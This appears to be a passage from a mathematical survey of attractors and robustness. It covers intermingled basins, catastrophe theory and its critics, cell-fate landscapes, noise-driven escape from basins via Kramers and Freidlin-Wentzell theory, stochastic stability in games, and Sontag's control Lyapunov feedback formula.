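Intermingled basins survive some changes of dynamics. Kan's theorem covers an open set of maps, and *On the non-robustness of intermingled basins* (2015) notes that the cylinder example is robust among maps that preserve both edges. A slight upward drift at the bottom would break this condition, because states on the edge would no longer stay there. The condition is natural in some models. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* uses a similar map for two species that compete until one is extinct. Changing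 their growth rates doesn't bring an extinct species back, so the map still preserves both edges.

More than two basins can intermingle. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes a quadratic map of the plane with three intermingled basins and establishes this partly by numerical verification. *Intermingled basins* (2026) extends Kan's construction from an interval to a sphere and also obtains three.

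### Matching the definition to the disturbance

The definitions give different targets for the four main examples.

| System | Smallest asymptotically stable set | Ruelle's attractor | Milnor's likely limit set | Statistical attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | Whole circle | Whole circle | θ = 0 | θ = 0 |
| x² − 1.401155… | None, only ever smaller ones around the Cantor set | Cantor set | Cantor set | Cantor set |
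| Pendulum with motor | Curve E = 2 | Curve E = 2 | Curve E = 2 | Upright position |
| Kan's map | Whole cylinder | Whole cylinder | Both edges | Both edges |

If the target has to withstand pushes, asymptotic stability is the best choice. If we allow a tolerance around the target, it also covers weak persistent disturbances and small changes to the dynamics. By this standard, the runner and Kan's map have no target smaller than the whole state space, so they are not optimizing systems. This seems right if "despite perturbations" is meant to exclude systems that a single tiny push can send all the way round or to a different destination.

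Ruelle's definition is better suited to systems under continual small shocks. It also counts the Cantor set as an attractor, whereas asymptotic stability would exclude it because of exceptional starting points that any realistic noise would push the system away from.

Milnor's definition suits a process that starts at random and then runs undisturbed. Later estimates of basin size sample random starts and count where they end, which measures the volume that this definition uses. For Kan's map, half of the starts would end at each edge, but the count wouldn't show that an arbitrarily small push can change which edge a start leads to. The statistical attractor is appropriate only if the goal permits departures that recur forever but take up a vanishing share of the time.

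A goal may also concern how much time the system spends in each part of its attractor, such as half on each side of the Lorenz attractor. A set of target states cannot express this goal, because the system visits both sides whatever the proportions. The target would have to be a probability distribution, such as an SRB measure, but Flint's definition allows only a set of configurations.

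## Catastrophe theory and the reaction against it, 1967 onward

In the late 1960s the French mathematician René Thom began using attractors that appear, move and vanish to explain how living things take shape. Others soon applied the idea to wars, prison riots and aggression in dogs, and by 1978 *catastrophe theory* was famous and heavily criticized. It was an ambitious early attempt to explain purposive behaviour through attractors, and most of its problems had little to do with the mathematics.

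### Thom's theorem

Thom owed much to the British embryologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each leading to a different type of cell. *Theory of cell fate* quotes Waddington's remark that the genes correspond to "the geological structure which moulds the form of the valley", and interprets the cell types as point attractors. Waddington used the word *chreod* for a pathway that development returns to after a disturbance. Thom adopted the word in *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse* (1972), and asked how many ways such a landscape can change.

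Suppose that a system moves straight downhill on a *potential* V, a smooth function of its state that depends on at most four parameters. The system's attractors are then the minima of V. Thom's theorem states that, for typical such potentials, a smooth change of variables near any equilibrium turns V into either a plain quadratic or one of seven standard forms, called the *elementary catastrophes*.

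| Catastrophe | Parameters | Standard form with all parameters at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | x³ |
| Cusp | 2 | x⁴ |
| Swallowtail | 3 | x⁵ |
| Butterfly | 4 | x⁶ |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | x³ + y³ |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | x³ − xy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | x²y + y⁴ |

The proof is difficult, but counting coincidences explains why the list is so short. At most equilibria V curves up or down in every direction, and a small change of parameters only shifts them. An equilibrium can appear or disappear only where the curvature is zero in some direction. This takes one coincidence and leaves x³ as the leading term. A second coincidence, in which the cubic term also vanishes, leaves x⁴, and so on up to x⁶. Four parameters can typically produce four coincidences at one point, but not five. For V to be flat in two directions, three second derivatives have to vanish together, which gives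 the umbilics. Three flat directions would need six to vanish. V stays quadratic in all the other directions, so a system with a thousand variables gains and loses equilibria in the same ways as a system with one or two.

Rand, Raju and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics*, point out that the theorem assumes strictly gradient dynamics and applies only close to a bifurcation. The runner on the circular track shows why both limits matter. With a slight headwind, the runner has one attracting and one repelling resting point. As the wind turns, the two points merge and vanish. Near the point where they merge, this is an ordinary fold. If the runner were moving downhill on a potential, the track would have to contain another minimum, but it has none, and the runner circles for ever.

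### The cusp

The cusp has two parameters, a and b, and the potential V = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx. Moving downhill on it gives

x′ = b + ax − x³,

so the equilibria satisfy x³ = ax + b. The slope of the rate is a − 3x², which means that an equilibrium attracts if 3x² is greater than a and repels if it is smaller. An attractor and a repeller merge where a = 3x². Putting this into the equation for the equilibria gives b = −2x³, and eliminating x gives

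4a³ = 27b².

On a chart of a against b, this is a pair of curves that meet in a sharp point at the origin. The system has two attractors separated by a repeller when (a, b) lies between the curves, and only one attractor when it lies outside them.

If a stays at 3 and b rises slowly from −3, the state starts near −2.10, passes −1.73 when b is zero, and reaches −1 when b is 2. There its attractor merges with the repeller and both disappear. The only equilibrium left is at 2, so the state jumps from −1 to 2. Lowering b back to zero does not reverse the jump, and only moves the state to 1.73. The state jumps back, from 1 to −2, only when b falls past −2. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*.

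A temporary change of dynamics can therefore have a permanent effect. The rule at b = 0 is the same before and after the excursion, but the system now rests at a different point, even though nobody pushed the state directly. Lowering a below zero, raising b a little and then raising a again also takes the system from −1.73 to 1.73, but without a jump. Whether a target survives a change of parameters can thus depend on the path the parameters take as well as their final values.

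The continuous version of the square-root problem is also a cusp. With a steady push p, the equilibria of x′ = −4x(x² − 2) + p satisfy x³ = 2x + p/4, so a is 2 and b is p/4. The folds occur at a push of about 4.35 in either direction, which is the intensity of attraction found earlier.

### Dogs, wars and prisons

The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman did most to popularize the theory. In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), he describes a machine that anyone can make from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. Both bands are attached near the disc's rim. The far end of one is fixed to a board, and the far end of the other is free to move. The position of the free end gives the two parameters, and the disc's angle is the state. In some places a tiny movement of the free end makes the disc swing abruptly to the other side, and marking those places on the board traces out four cusps. The potential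 is the energy stored in the bands, and friction makes the disc settle at a minimum.

Zeeman applied the same geometry to a dog's behaviour. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had proposed that a dog's open mouth indicates rage and its flattened ears indicate fear. Zeeman took rage and fear as the two parameters and ranked the dog's behaviour from retreat, through growling, to attack. In the model, a dog that is both angry and afraid will attack or flee but is unlikely to stay neutral. If an attacking dog becomes steadily more frightened, it keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly runs away. A frightened dog that grows angrier may suddenly attack, but at a different combination of rage and fear.

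Zeeman inferred the shape of the whole surface from the fact that behaviour has two likely forms when both emotions are strong. The article contains no measurements of dogs apart from Lorenz's facial cues. The war model, which Zeeman developed with C. A. Isnard, uses threat and cost as parameters, and the stock-market model uses excess demand and the share of the market held by speculators. The article gives no data for either. A model of anorexia uses the butterfly, whose third minimum represents a way back to normal eating. Zeeman reports that in a survey of 1,000 patients, only those treated by J. Hevesi, the psychotherapist who helped develop the model, said they were completely cured. This may be evidence about the therapy, but it gives little support to the butterfly model.

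The work on prison riots relied more on data. Zeeman and four colleagues used 1972 records from Gartree prison in England to estimate tension and alienation among the inmates, which served as the parameters of a cusp model, though the records covered only that prison and that year.

Zeeman admitted that the behavioural models were only "phenomenological" and did not yet explain anything. They lacked a mechanism to keep the dog on the surface, as friction and the rubber bands do for the disc. Zeeman proposed that moods are attractors of the brain's dynamics, probably in the limbic system. Nobody had identified these attractors. Zeeman's explanation was circular because it inferred them from the stability of moods and then used them to explain that stability.

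### The critique of 1978

Sussmann had already published a preliminary study of the applications, *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), from what he called a "Popperian" view of science. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) treated the war model as typical and argued that such models only restate the fact that behaviour changes suddenly. A longer version, of a hundred pages, appeared in the journal *Synthese*.

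Catastrophe theory drew on Stephen Smale's work on structural stability, but he reached a similar verdict in a 1978 review of Zeeman's selected papers. He thought that the theory had limited substance and great pretension, and that good models begin with close study of the phenomenon rather than with the mathematics. John Guckenheimer, who reviewed the controversy in the same year, had pointed out in 1973 that classifying potentials does not fully classify the gradient systems built on them. Two systems can have equivalent potentials and still differ in which saddle or attractor a path reaches.

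None of this disproved Thom's theorem, but people had claimed more for it than it proves. Zeeman wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abrupt effect, "the process must be described by a catastrophe". The theorem does not guarantee this without a potential, and the runner is a counterexample to Zeeman's claim. This mathematical error was less serious than the faults in the modelling.

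One problem was the choice of variables. Nothing in nature determines how far growling is from attacking, or whether a blockade lies halfway between surrender and war. The theorem allows any smooth change of variables, so it fixes only the general shape of the surface and does not determine where on a chosen scale the jumps occur. Zeeman also had to choose how to orient the axes. In the dog model, rage and fear point to opposite sides of the cusp, while in the stock-market model one axis runs down the middle.

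The potential itself also needed justification. For the disc, it comes from physics. For the war model, Zeeman proposed that a government keeps adjusting its policy to increase public support. That is at least a definite mechanism, but someone would have to show that governments behave this way. Zeeman also conceded that the brain has rhythms as well as resting states, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between rhythms. The converse theorems don't justify assuming a potential, because a system with a Lyapunov function need not move straight downhill on it, and the function may no longer apply once the target disappears.

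The models were also fitted after the fact. Two kinds of behaviour suggested a cusp and three suggested a butterfly, so modellers could always find something on the list to fit. When a prediction failed, they could usually repair the model. For example, the cusp implies that share prices should sometimes jump suddenly upwards, and Zeeman explained the absence of such jumps by letting prices affect the parameters. This may be correct, but it makes the model harder to test. Zeeman's model of territorial fish is easier to test. It implies that a fish chasing an intruder gives up farther from its nest than the point at which a retreating fish turns to fight, and an observer could measure both distances.

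Defenders of the theory replied in different ways. Isnard and Zeeman had described their examples as modest suggestions for specialists to take up, and Zeeman looked forward to experimental tests. In interviews quoted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), Thom took it as a compliment when critics charged that the theory produced only metaphors, and argued that many analogies have an exact mathematical form. In a passage collected in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by René Frédéric Thom*, he said the theory's proper aim was to classify all possible types of analogous situations. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* later conceded that the practical results were limited and defended the theory on philosophical grounds. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blamed much of the hostility on simplistic applications not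 designed for statistical testing, and recommended versions with an explicit random component.

Thom's reply is a fair defence of the classification, but in it he gives up most of the claims made for the applications. Two systems that share a cusp jump in similar ways, but this doesn't show that they have similar causes or that either is trying to reach a goal.

### Landscapes fitted to cells

The approach came back in embryology, where Thom had started. Rand and colleagues weaken the assumption of a strict potential. They consider systems that have finitely many equilibria, no cycles and no paths that escape to infinity, and that are structurally stable except at bifurcations. Such a system always has a Lyapunov function, which gives the height of Waddington's landscape. But the height alone doesn't determine where a cell goes when it leaves an attractor.

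Suppose a progenitor cell can become type B or type C, and a path leads from the progenitor's attractor over a nearby saddle and down to B. If a signal shifts this path until it meets the saddle between B and C and then passes it, the path leads to C instead. Rand and colleagues call this a *heteroclinic flip*. It changes the outcome from B to C without creating or destroying an attractor, so it isn't on Thom's list. According to *A geometrical perspective on development* (2023), folds and flips are the only bifurcations needed to turn any such system into any other with the same topology. With three cell types and two external controls, one can list every qualitative possibility, however many genes are involved.

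The elementary catastrophes are still useful as components. *Quantifying cell transitions in C. elegans with data-fitted landscape models* builds a landscape for the worm's vulva by joining a fold to a cusp. The fold separates vulval from non-vulval cells, and the cusp separates the two vulval types.

Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues (2022), in *Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics*, tested a landscape on mouse stem cells. They controlled two signals, WNT and FGF, and measured five marker proteins in individual cells. The cells first become either anterior neural cells or an intermediate type, the caudal epiblast. Caudal epiblast cells then become either posterior neural cells or mesoderm, which forms tissues of the trunk. In the fitted landscape, the first decision works by folds, so all the cells leave in the same direction. The second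 decision works by a flip, and random fluctuations divide the cells between the two fates.

The model had 20 parameters. The team fitted it to 343 measured proportions of cell types from seven treatments and kept four other treatments for checking. Overall, the model agreed well with the results of those four. It also reproduced how cells that had begun to leave the starting state returned to it when WNT activation stopped after 12 hours, which no treatment in the fitting data had included.

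The model failed a harder test, in which the team interrupted WNT activation with two short breaks. It predicted that about half the cells would be anterior neural by day 5 and almost none would still be caudal epiblast, but in the experiment few cells became anterior neural and many stayed caudal epiblast. The fit had made the caudal epiblast attractor too weak. After refitting, the team correctly predicted that anterior neural cells would keep their identity if they received both signals on day 4, and that blocking FGF in the absence of WNT activation would drive caudal epiblast cells towards a posterior neural fate.

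*Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models* (Fontaine, Delás and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the developing spinal cord, which responds to a signal called Sonic Hedgehog. The model correctly predicted that delaying a strong signal by 24 hours would turn most cells into a type that gives rise to motor neurons. For the reverse experiment, in which the signal stopped, the model wrongly predicted that many cells would become stuck in an earlier state, assuming the landscape responded at once. Almost none did, and fitting the model to the new data gave nearly the same landscape as for continuous exposure.

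In the cusp's form of memory, the potential returns to its old form and only the state is different. Here the fitted landscape itself did not return, so the signal must have changed something in the cells that the model doesn't count as part of the state. With that variable included, the lasting change could be ordinary hysteresis in a larger system.

Fontaine and colleagues also found two routes to one cell type, p3. They predicted that most p3 cells would arrive by the slower route if the signal was delayed, and this matched the results of an experiment they had not used for fitting. Data from human tissue grown in the laboratory showed a similar arrangement of cell states, and after refitting, the same landscape matched the proportions of cells in each state.

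These models are better than Zeeman's dog because the experimenters set the controls themselves and measured the cell types separately from the landscape. The models also gave numerical predictions for treatments outside the fitting data. These predictions could be tested, and some failed. An attractor identified this way explains something because it predicts how cells will respond to disturbances that were not used to identify it.

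The approach still depends on modelling choices. Rand and colleagues exclude cycles by assumption. Sáez and colleagues added a memory of past WNT activation because they could not fit the data without it, and replaced a linear response to dose with a curved one when the first version was off by 40 per cent for posterior neural cells. The geometry can also be hard to determine. *TrajectoryGeometry suggests cell fate decisions can involve branches rather than bifurcations* proposes that some cells follow a default valley from which a second valley opens along a broad, shallow stretch. The paper notes that a flip landscape can accommodate this too, so the final proportions of cell types may not be enough to decide between the two accounts. Distinguishing them would require observing cells before they reach their final types.

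## Noise and escape from attractors, 1970 onward

In the landscapes fitted to stem cells, random fluctuations determine which of two fates a cell takes. Fluctuations can also push a system out of an attractor it has already reached. The usual model of noise puts no upper limit on the size of fluctuations, so a noisy system eventually leaves any bounded basin. The claim that such a system converges "despite perturbations" is therefore a claim about how long it stays near its target.

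The model adds Brownian motion W to the rule x′ = b(x):

dx = b(x) dt + √(2ε) dW.

Over a short time Δt, W changes by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with variance Δt, regardless of its earlier changes. The parameter ε sets the strength of the noise. If the noise acts in every direction, then from any state in a bounded basin, the chance that it carries the system out within the next unit of time is at least some fixed p > 0, which may be tiny. The chance of staying for n units is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. By contrast, a disturbance that always stays below the intensity of attraction can never drive the system out.

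### The Eyring-Kramers law

Chemists met this problem first, because a molecule often needs a chance boost from heat to get over an energy barrier and react. Svante Arrhenius justified a law in 1889 by which the mean waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Henry Eyring in 1935 and the physicist Hendrik Kramers in 1940 worked out the factor in front of the exponential. For a system with one variable that moves downhill on a potential V, Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives the mean time to cross from a minimum at a, over a barrier at s, to the next minimum as approximately

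2π / √(V″(a) |V″(s)|) × exp[(V(s) − V(a))/ε].

Take the double well V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier at 0. The curvature V″ is 2 at the minima and −1 at the barrier, and the barrier is ¼ high, so the mean crossing time is about 4.44 e^(1/(4ε)). At ε = 0.05 this is about 660, and at ε = 0.025 it is about 98,000. Halving the noise therefore multiplies the time by about 150. Halving it again multiplies the time by 22,000, to about two billion. (The formula is exact only in the limit of weak noise. Solving the one-dimensional problem exactly gives about 730 and 102,000.)

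Without noise, a system near −1 recovers from a small push within a few units of time. With noise at ε = 0.05, it has about a 93 per cent chance of not crossing to 1 within 50 units. After 5,000 units, it has probably crossed several times and is about equally likely to be in either well. The system therefore has a robust target at −1 over 50 units but not over 5,000. Only a probability distribution persists indefinitely, proportional to e^(−V/ε) and with a peak at each minimum of V.

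With more variables, the formula also includes the curvatures in the other directions, so a broader mountain pass makes crossing quicker. Berglund remarks that a full proof took surprisingly long. Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein completed one in 2004, according to *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015), which extends the law to systems without an energy function. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) treats particles with inertia.

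### A test with two laser beams

Physicists used Kramers' theory for almost sixty years but could rarely check it, because they rarely knew the potential well enough. Lowell McCann, Mark Dykman and Brage Golding published a direct test in 1999. They focused two parallel laser beams in water to make two adjacent traps for a silica sphere 0.6 micrometres across. Collisions with water molecules supplied the noise. A camera took 200 pictures a second, and a computer used them to calculate the sphere's position in three dimensions.

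The team worked out the potential from the sphere's recorded positions, so they didn't have to assume its shape. The sphere spends time at each position in proportion to exp(−U/k_BT), where U is its potential energy, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so the logarithm of the recorded distribution gives U. They then used U to calculate the crossing rates by Kramers' theory and compared them with the crossings they had counted. Dykman and Golding (2001), in *Controlling Activated Processes*, report excellent agreement, with no adjustable parameters, over a range in which the rates varied by nearly three orders of magnitude.

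This is strong evidence, but only for systems with a potential energy. Both sets of numbers came from the same recordings, but a distribution of positions doesn't include the order in which the sphere visited them, so it could not have guaranteed the right rates. Kruse (2004), in *Thermally Activated Escape from a Periodically Modulated Optical Trap*, used a later version of the apparatus to find the sphere's most probable route between the traps. On this route, the sphere moves along the beams as well as across them, and the restoring force along the beams is much weaker.

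Drag in water is so strong that the sphere's inertia does not matter. Kramers had also considered weak friction, where a particle gains energy from its surroundings too slowly to escape often. The escape rate is therefore highest at some intermediate friction. *Direct Measurement of Kramers' Turnover with a Levitated Nanoparticle* (2017) tested this with a silica particle of 68 nanometres radius in a vacuum chamber, where changing the gas pressure changes the friction.

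### The cost of a path

Most systems have no energy function from which to read the height of a barrier. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out what to use instead in papers of 1969 and 1970. Their theory starts with how unlikely each path is. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives this in a few lines. Suppose that the system moves with velocity v at a state where its own dynamics would give it velocity b. The noise has to supply the difference, and the probability density of its doing so over a short time Δt is proportional to exp(−|v − b|²Δt/(4ε)). The pushes at different times are independent, so one multiplies these factors along the path. The probability of following a path closely is then roughly e^(−S/ε), where

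S = ¼ ∫ |x′ − b(x)|² dt

is the *cost* of the path, usually called its action. It is zero only if the system follows its own dynamics throughout.

The *quasipotential* Φ(x) is the least action needed to reach x from the attractor, over all paths and all durations. In the double well, the least-action path from −1 up to the barrier is the ordinary descent run backwards, and its action is the height climbed, ¼. Climbing at twice or half that speed multiplies the action by 9/8, which makes the climb about 3.5 times less likely at ε = 0.025 and about 270,000 times less likely at ε = 0.0025. As the noise weakens, nearly all escapes therefore follow the least-action path.

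In systems without an energy function, the way out need not be the way in reversed. Take

x′ = −x − y, y′ = x − y,

whose paths spiral anticlockwise into the origin. The quasipotential is (x² + y²)/2, and the cheapest path outwards also turns anticlockwise. The noise has to overcome the inward pull, but the rotation costs nothing.

Φ never rises along the paths of the noise-free system, so it is a Lyapunov function wherever it is smooth enough. Many other functions also fall along those paths, but Φ gives the odds of a fluctuation as well. For x′ = −x and y′ = −y, noise gives a reason to prefer one of the Lyapunov functions x² + ky² over the others. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, Φ is (x² + y²)/2. If its variance is k times smaller in the y direction, Φ is (x² + ky²)/2. If one reads Φ as the system's objective, that objective depends on the noise from its surroundings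 as well as on its dynamics.

Let h be the lowest value of Φ on the boundary of a region that contains the attractor and lies inside its basin. The mean time to leave the region grows like e^(h/ε), and the system almost always leaves near the point on the boundary where Φ is lowest. Berglund's sketch of the proof treats escape as a series of attempts. In each time interval of some fixed length, the system has a probability of about e^(−h/ε) of leaving. If it doesn't leave, it relaxes towards the attractor and another attempt begins. The effect of the starting point soon fades, so it doesn't change the exponent. In 1983 Martin Day proved that the waiting time becomes exponentially distributed as the noise weakens, which means that a system that has stayed in the region for a long time is no more likely to leave soon than one that has just settled there.

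*Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (2025) extends these estimates to systems whose rule changes over time.

### Width and depth

The width of a basin is the distance from its attractor to its edge, and its depth is h, which measures how hard it is for noise to push the system to the edge. Replacing x′ = x − x³ with x′ = ½(x − x³) in the double well halves the system's speed but leaves every path and both basins unchanged. But the depth falls from ¼ to ⅛, and at ε = 0.025 the mean crossing time falls from about 98,000 to about 1,300. Counting where random starts end up would not reveal any difference between the two systems.

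Depth can also change when the speed along the direct route doesn't. Yan gives a version of a model by Robert Maier and Daniel Stein, which adds a second variable to the double well:

x′ = x − x³ − (β + 1)xy², y′ = −(1 + x²)y.

The attractors are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the line x = 0 divides their basins. The straight path from either attractor to the saddle at the origin has an action of ¼. None of this depends on β. When β is at most 3, the straight path has the least action. Above 3, a curved path to the same saddle has a smaller action, so escapes become exponentially more frequent even though the basins are unchanged.

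In the original double well, each basin has a width of 1, an intensity of attraction of about 0.385 and a depth of 0.25. The depth is the speed at which the dynamics carries the system back towards the attractor, integrated over the distance from the attractor to the basin's edge. Of these three measures, only the depth determines how the time the system stays in the basin grows as the noise weakens. If a drifting parameter makes a basin shallower, noise may expel the system before the attractor disappears.

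The speed of recovery from a small push is a poor guide to any of these. Yan simulates a food chain of one resource and one consumer that has two stable states. The slowest recovery rate at state A is 0.0474, about half the 0.0927 at state B, yet the system spends over 64 per cent of its time near A. The noise in the simulation is too strong for the theory's exponents to apply exactly. *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015) proposes the quasipotential as a measure of stability for ecological models like this one, which generally have no energy function.

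### Metastable states

A state is *metastable* if the system stays near it for much longer than it takes to settle there, but eventually leaves. Suppose a system has three wells in a row, A, B and C. The barrier is 1 from A to B and 2 from B back to A, and it is 4 from B to C and 3 from C back to B. Ignoring constant factors, the time to cross a barrier is exp(barrier/ε). At ε = 0.2, the system leaves A after about 150 units of time and returns from B after about 22,000. It leaves C after about 3 million, but takes about 500 million to reach C from B. Over a few million units, A and B therefore act as a single metastable state, within which the system moves back and forth many times.

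To find where the system spends most of its time in the long run, Freidlin and Wentzell calculate, for each attractor, the smallest total action of any set of moves that leads to it from all the others. This total is 2 + 3 = 5 for A, 1 + 3 = 4 for B and 1 + 4 = 5 for C. B has the lowest total, so as the noise weakens the system spends almost all its time near B. C is the hardest to leave, but it is also hard to reach. Yan works out a similar case for three attractors on a circle, where a net circulation rules out an energy function.

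A target set may therefore need a different definition for each time scale. Over a thousand time units, B and C can each be a target on their own, but over a few million, A and B must be combined into one target for the system to stay in it.

### Choosing between equilibria in games

Economists used the same reasoning to predict which of several equilibria a population will end up playing. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which more successful strategies spread, while players occasionally switch strategies at random, or "mutate". As mutations become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at only some of its equilibria, which are called *stochastically stable*.

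Suppose each player in a population can hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag pays 4 if one's partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. If everybody hunts stag, nobody gains by switching alone, and the same is true of hare. Stag is the better choice only if more than three quarters of the population hunts it. About a quarter of the players have to switch by mistake to upset the stag equilibrium, but about three quarters have to switch to upset the hare equilibrium. If mistakes are rare enough, the population almost always hunts hare, although everyone would earn more if all hunted stag.

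Hare is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this one means that hare is the better choice against a partner who picks at random. Yildiz (2024) states in the lecture slides *Learning* that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in symmetric games with two players and two strategies. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) attributes the same prediction, for two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, to the theory of stochastic stability that Peyton Young published in 1993. The equilibrium with the wider basin is selected here because the difficulty of escape is measured by the number of mistakes it takes to reach the basin's edge. If some mistakes were more likely than others, the widest basin might again not be the deepest.

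The predicted outcome may also take too long to arrive to matter. In a population of 100 where each player has a 1 per cent chance of erring in each period and corrects any error by the next, 25 or more players err at once about once in 10²⁷ periods. A population that starts out hunting stag would, for practical purposes, keep doing so.

### Computing the quasipotential

Most models have no known formula for Φ, so researchers calculate it numerically. The *ordered upwind method* covers the state space with a grid and works outwards from the attractor. At each step it fixes the value of Φ at the remaining grid point where the estimate is lowest. It finds the route with the lowest action even if there are several candidates. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Yan considers the method practical mainly for two or three variables.

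The *geometric minimum action method* calculates one path at a time between two chosen states, gradually bending it to reduce its action. It represents the path's shape but not its timing, because the path of least action takes infinitely long to leave an equilibrium. The method can handle hundreds of variables but may settle on a path whose action is only a local minimum. For example, if it starts from the straight path in Maier and Stein's model, it stays there even when β is above 3. Ranking M attractors takes M(M − 1) calculations, one for each ordered pair.

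Newer versions represent the path with a neural network. Yan reports their use on models of turbulence and of *active matter*, whose particles propel themselves. Yan solved one active-matter model with 256 grid points. Its particles can be spread evenly or separated into a dense and a dilute region. Separation starts from a single small region that grows. In the reverse transition, the region first splits in two, and the halves drift apart and dissolve.

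Simulations can check these calculations when the noise isn't too weak. In *Activated escape of periodically driven systems*, Dykman, Golding and colleagues (2001) built an electronic circuit that follows the double-well equation, drove it with both noise of strength 0.021 to 0.04 and a periodic force, and ran computer simulations. Theory and measurements agreed without adjustable parameters once the calculation included the factor in front of the exponential. The force lowered the effective barrier to escape by up to about 4.2ε, which by their formula raises the average escape rate about thirteenfold.

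The quasipotential doesn't determine the factor in front of the exponential, and at any actual noise level, a route with slightly higher action can be the usual one if there are many more ways to take it. Yan's example is the onset of turbulence in a fluid between two sliding plates, where the observed transitions don't follow the path of least action.

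## Feedback that creates attractors and withstands disturbance, 1983 onward

The landscapes and potentials in the last two sections already had attractors. Control engineers instead choose a target and then look for an input that turns it into an attractor. In 1983 the mathematician Zvi Artstein showed that, for a large class of systems, this is possible exactly when a certain kind of Lyapunov function exists. In the same year the control theorist Roger Brockett found a simple reason why it is often impossible.

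A controlled system can be written as x′ = f(x, u), where the *input* u is something the controller can set at each moment, such as a torque. A *feedback* is a rule u = k(x) that picks the input from the current state. It turns the system into an ordinary dynamical system, x′ = f(x, k(x)). For example, x′ = x + u moves away from zero if u = 0, but the feedback u = −3x turns it into x′ = −2x, which converges to zero. The same equation also describes many systems with no controller, and you can't tell from the equation which part came from the feedback.

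### Choosing V first

A *control Lyapunov function* V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and arbitrarily large far away. At every state other than the target, some input must make V decrease, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function decreases under a given rule.

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, a survey from 1999, gives the example of a frictionless weight on a spring with an external force u:

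x′ = y, y′ = −x + u.

Let V = (3/2)x² + xy + y². V changes at the rate −x² + xy + y² + (x + 2y)u. If x + 2y isn't zero, a large enough force in the right direction makes this rate negative. If x = −2y, the force has no effect on the rate, which is −5y² and so negative anyway. The spring's energy would not work in place of V, because at the end of each swing no force can make the energy start falling at once. Sontag notes that the same idea appears well outside engineering, for instance in the scores that game-playing programs give to positions.

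Artstein's theorem covers systems in which the input enters linearly, x′ = f(x) + u g(x). Such a system has a differentiable control Lyapunov function exactly when some feedback, continuous except possibly at the target, makes the target asymptotically stable from every starting state. The converse theorems show that if such a feedback exists, so does a control Lyapunov function. Artstein proved the other direction by piecing together local choices of input, but gave no formula for the feedback. Sontag (1989) supplied a formula in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*.

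Let a = ∇V · f and b = ∇V · g, so that V changes at the rate a + bu. Since V is a control Lyapunov function, a is negative wherever b is zero, except at the target. Sontag fixes a state, treats a and b as plain numbers, and considers an auxiliary system z′ = az + bu with the cost ∫(u² + b²z²) dt. The cheapest feedback for it is u = −bpz, where p is the positive solution of

b²p² − 2ap − b² = 0.

Using −bp as the input of the original system gives

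u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b if b ≠ 0, and u = 0 if b = 0.

Substituting this into a + bu gives −√(a² + b⁴), so V decreases everywhere except at the target. Dividing by b causes no problem when b is small and a is negative, because the numerator is then about b⁴/(2|a|) and u shrinks to zero along with b.

The weight b² in the cost keeps the input small near the target. With a weight of 1, the root would contain b² instead of b⁴. V would still fall, but the input would be 1 or −1 wherever a = 0, even very close to the target. With the weight b², the input at those points is −b. The resulting feedback is continuous at the target whenever arbitrarily small inputs are enough to make V fall near the target.

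The formula also avoids cancelling dynamics that already move the state toward the target. For x′ = −x³ + u and V = x²/2, it gives u = x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1), which is about −0.17 at x = 3. Cancelling the cubic term to obtain x′ = −x would require an input of 24 there, which pushes away from the target and slows the state's return.

*From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) lists versions of the formula, including ones for bounded inputs, unknown parameters and random noise.

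The paper calls the extensions too numerous to survey in full, and new ones are still appearing. *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (2026) covers families of such feedbacks. "Inverse-optimal" means that the feedback minimizes a running cost that the designer works out after choosing the feedback.

When a controller uses Sontag's formula, V is a better candidate for the system's objective than a function from the converse theorems. The controller calculates its input from V, so replacing V with another function changes how the system moves. But the system's paths alone still don't identify V. To identify it, one has to inspect the controller, and Flint's definition is meant to make such inspection unnecessary.

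### Basins and rotating bodies

Under a continuous rule, one can always stretch and bend the basin of an asymptotically stable equilibrium into Euclidean space of the same dimension. The result goes back to F. Wesley Wilson's 1967 work on the level surfaces of Lyapunov functions, although Sontag credits it to John Milnor. It holds because any closed and bounded piece of the basin eventually flows into a small ball around the equilibrium. Running time backwards therefore stretches the ball, without tearing it, until it covers that piece. The whole basin is a growing union of such stretched balls, so it can't have a hole or close up on itself like a circle or a sphere.

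Sontag describes a dog trying to reach a motionless cat on the far side of an obstacle. Because the region the dog can move through has a hole in it, the dog's rule for choosing a direction must switch abruptly between left and right at some position.

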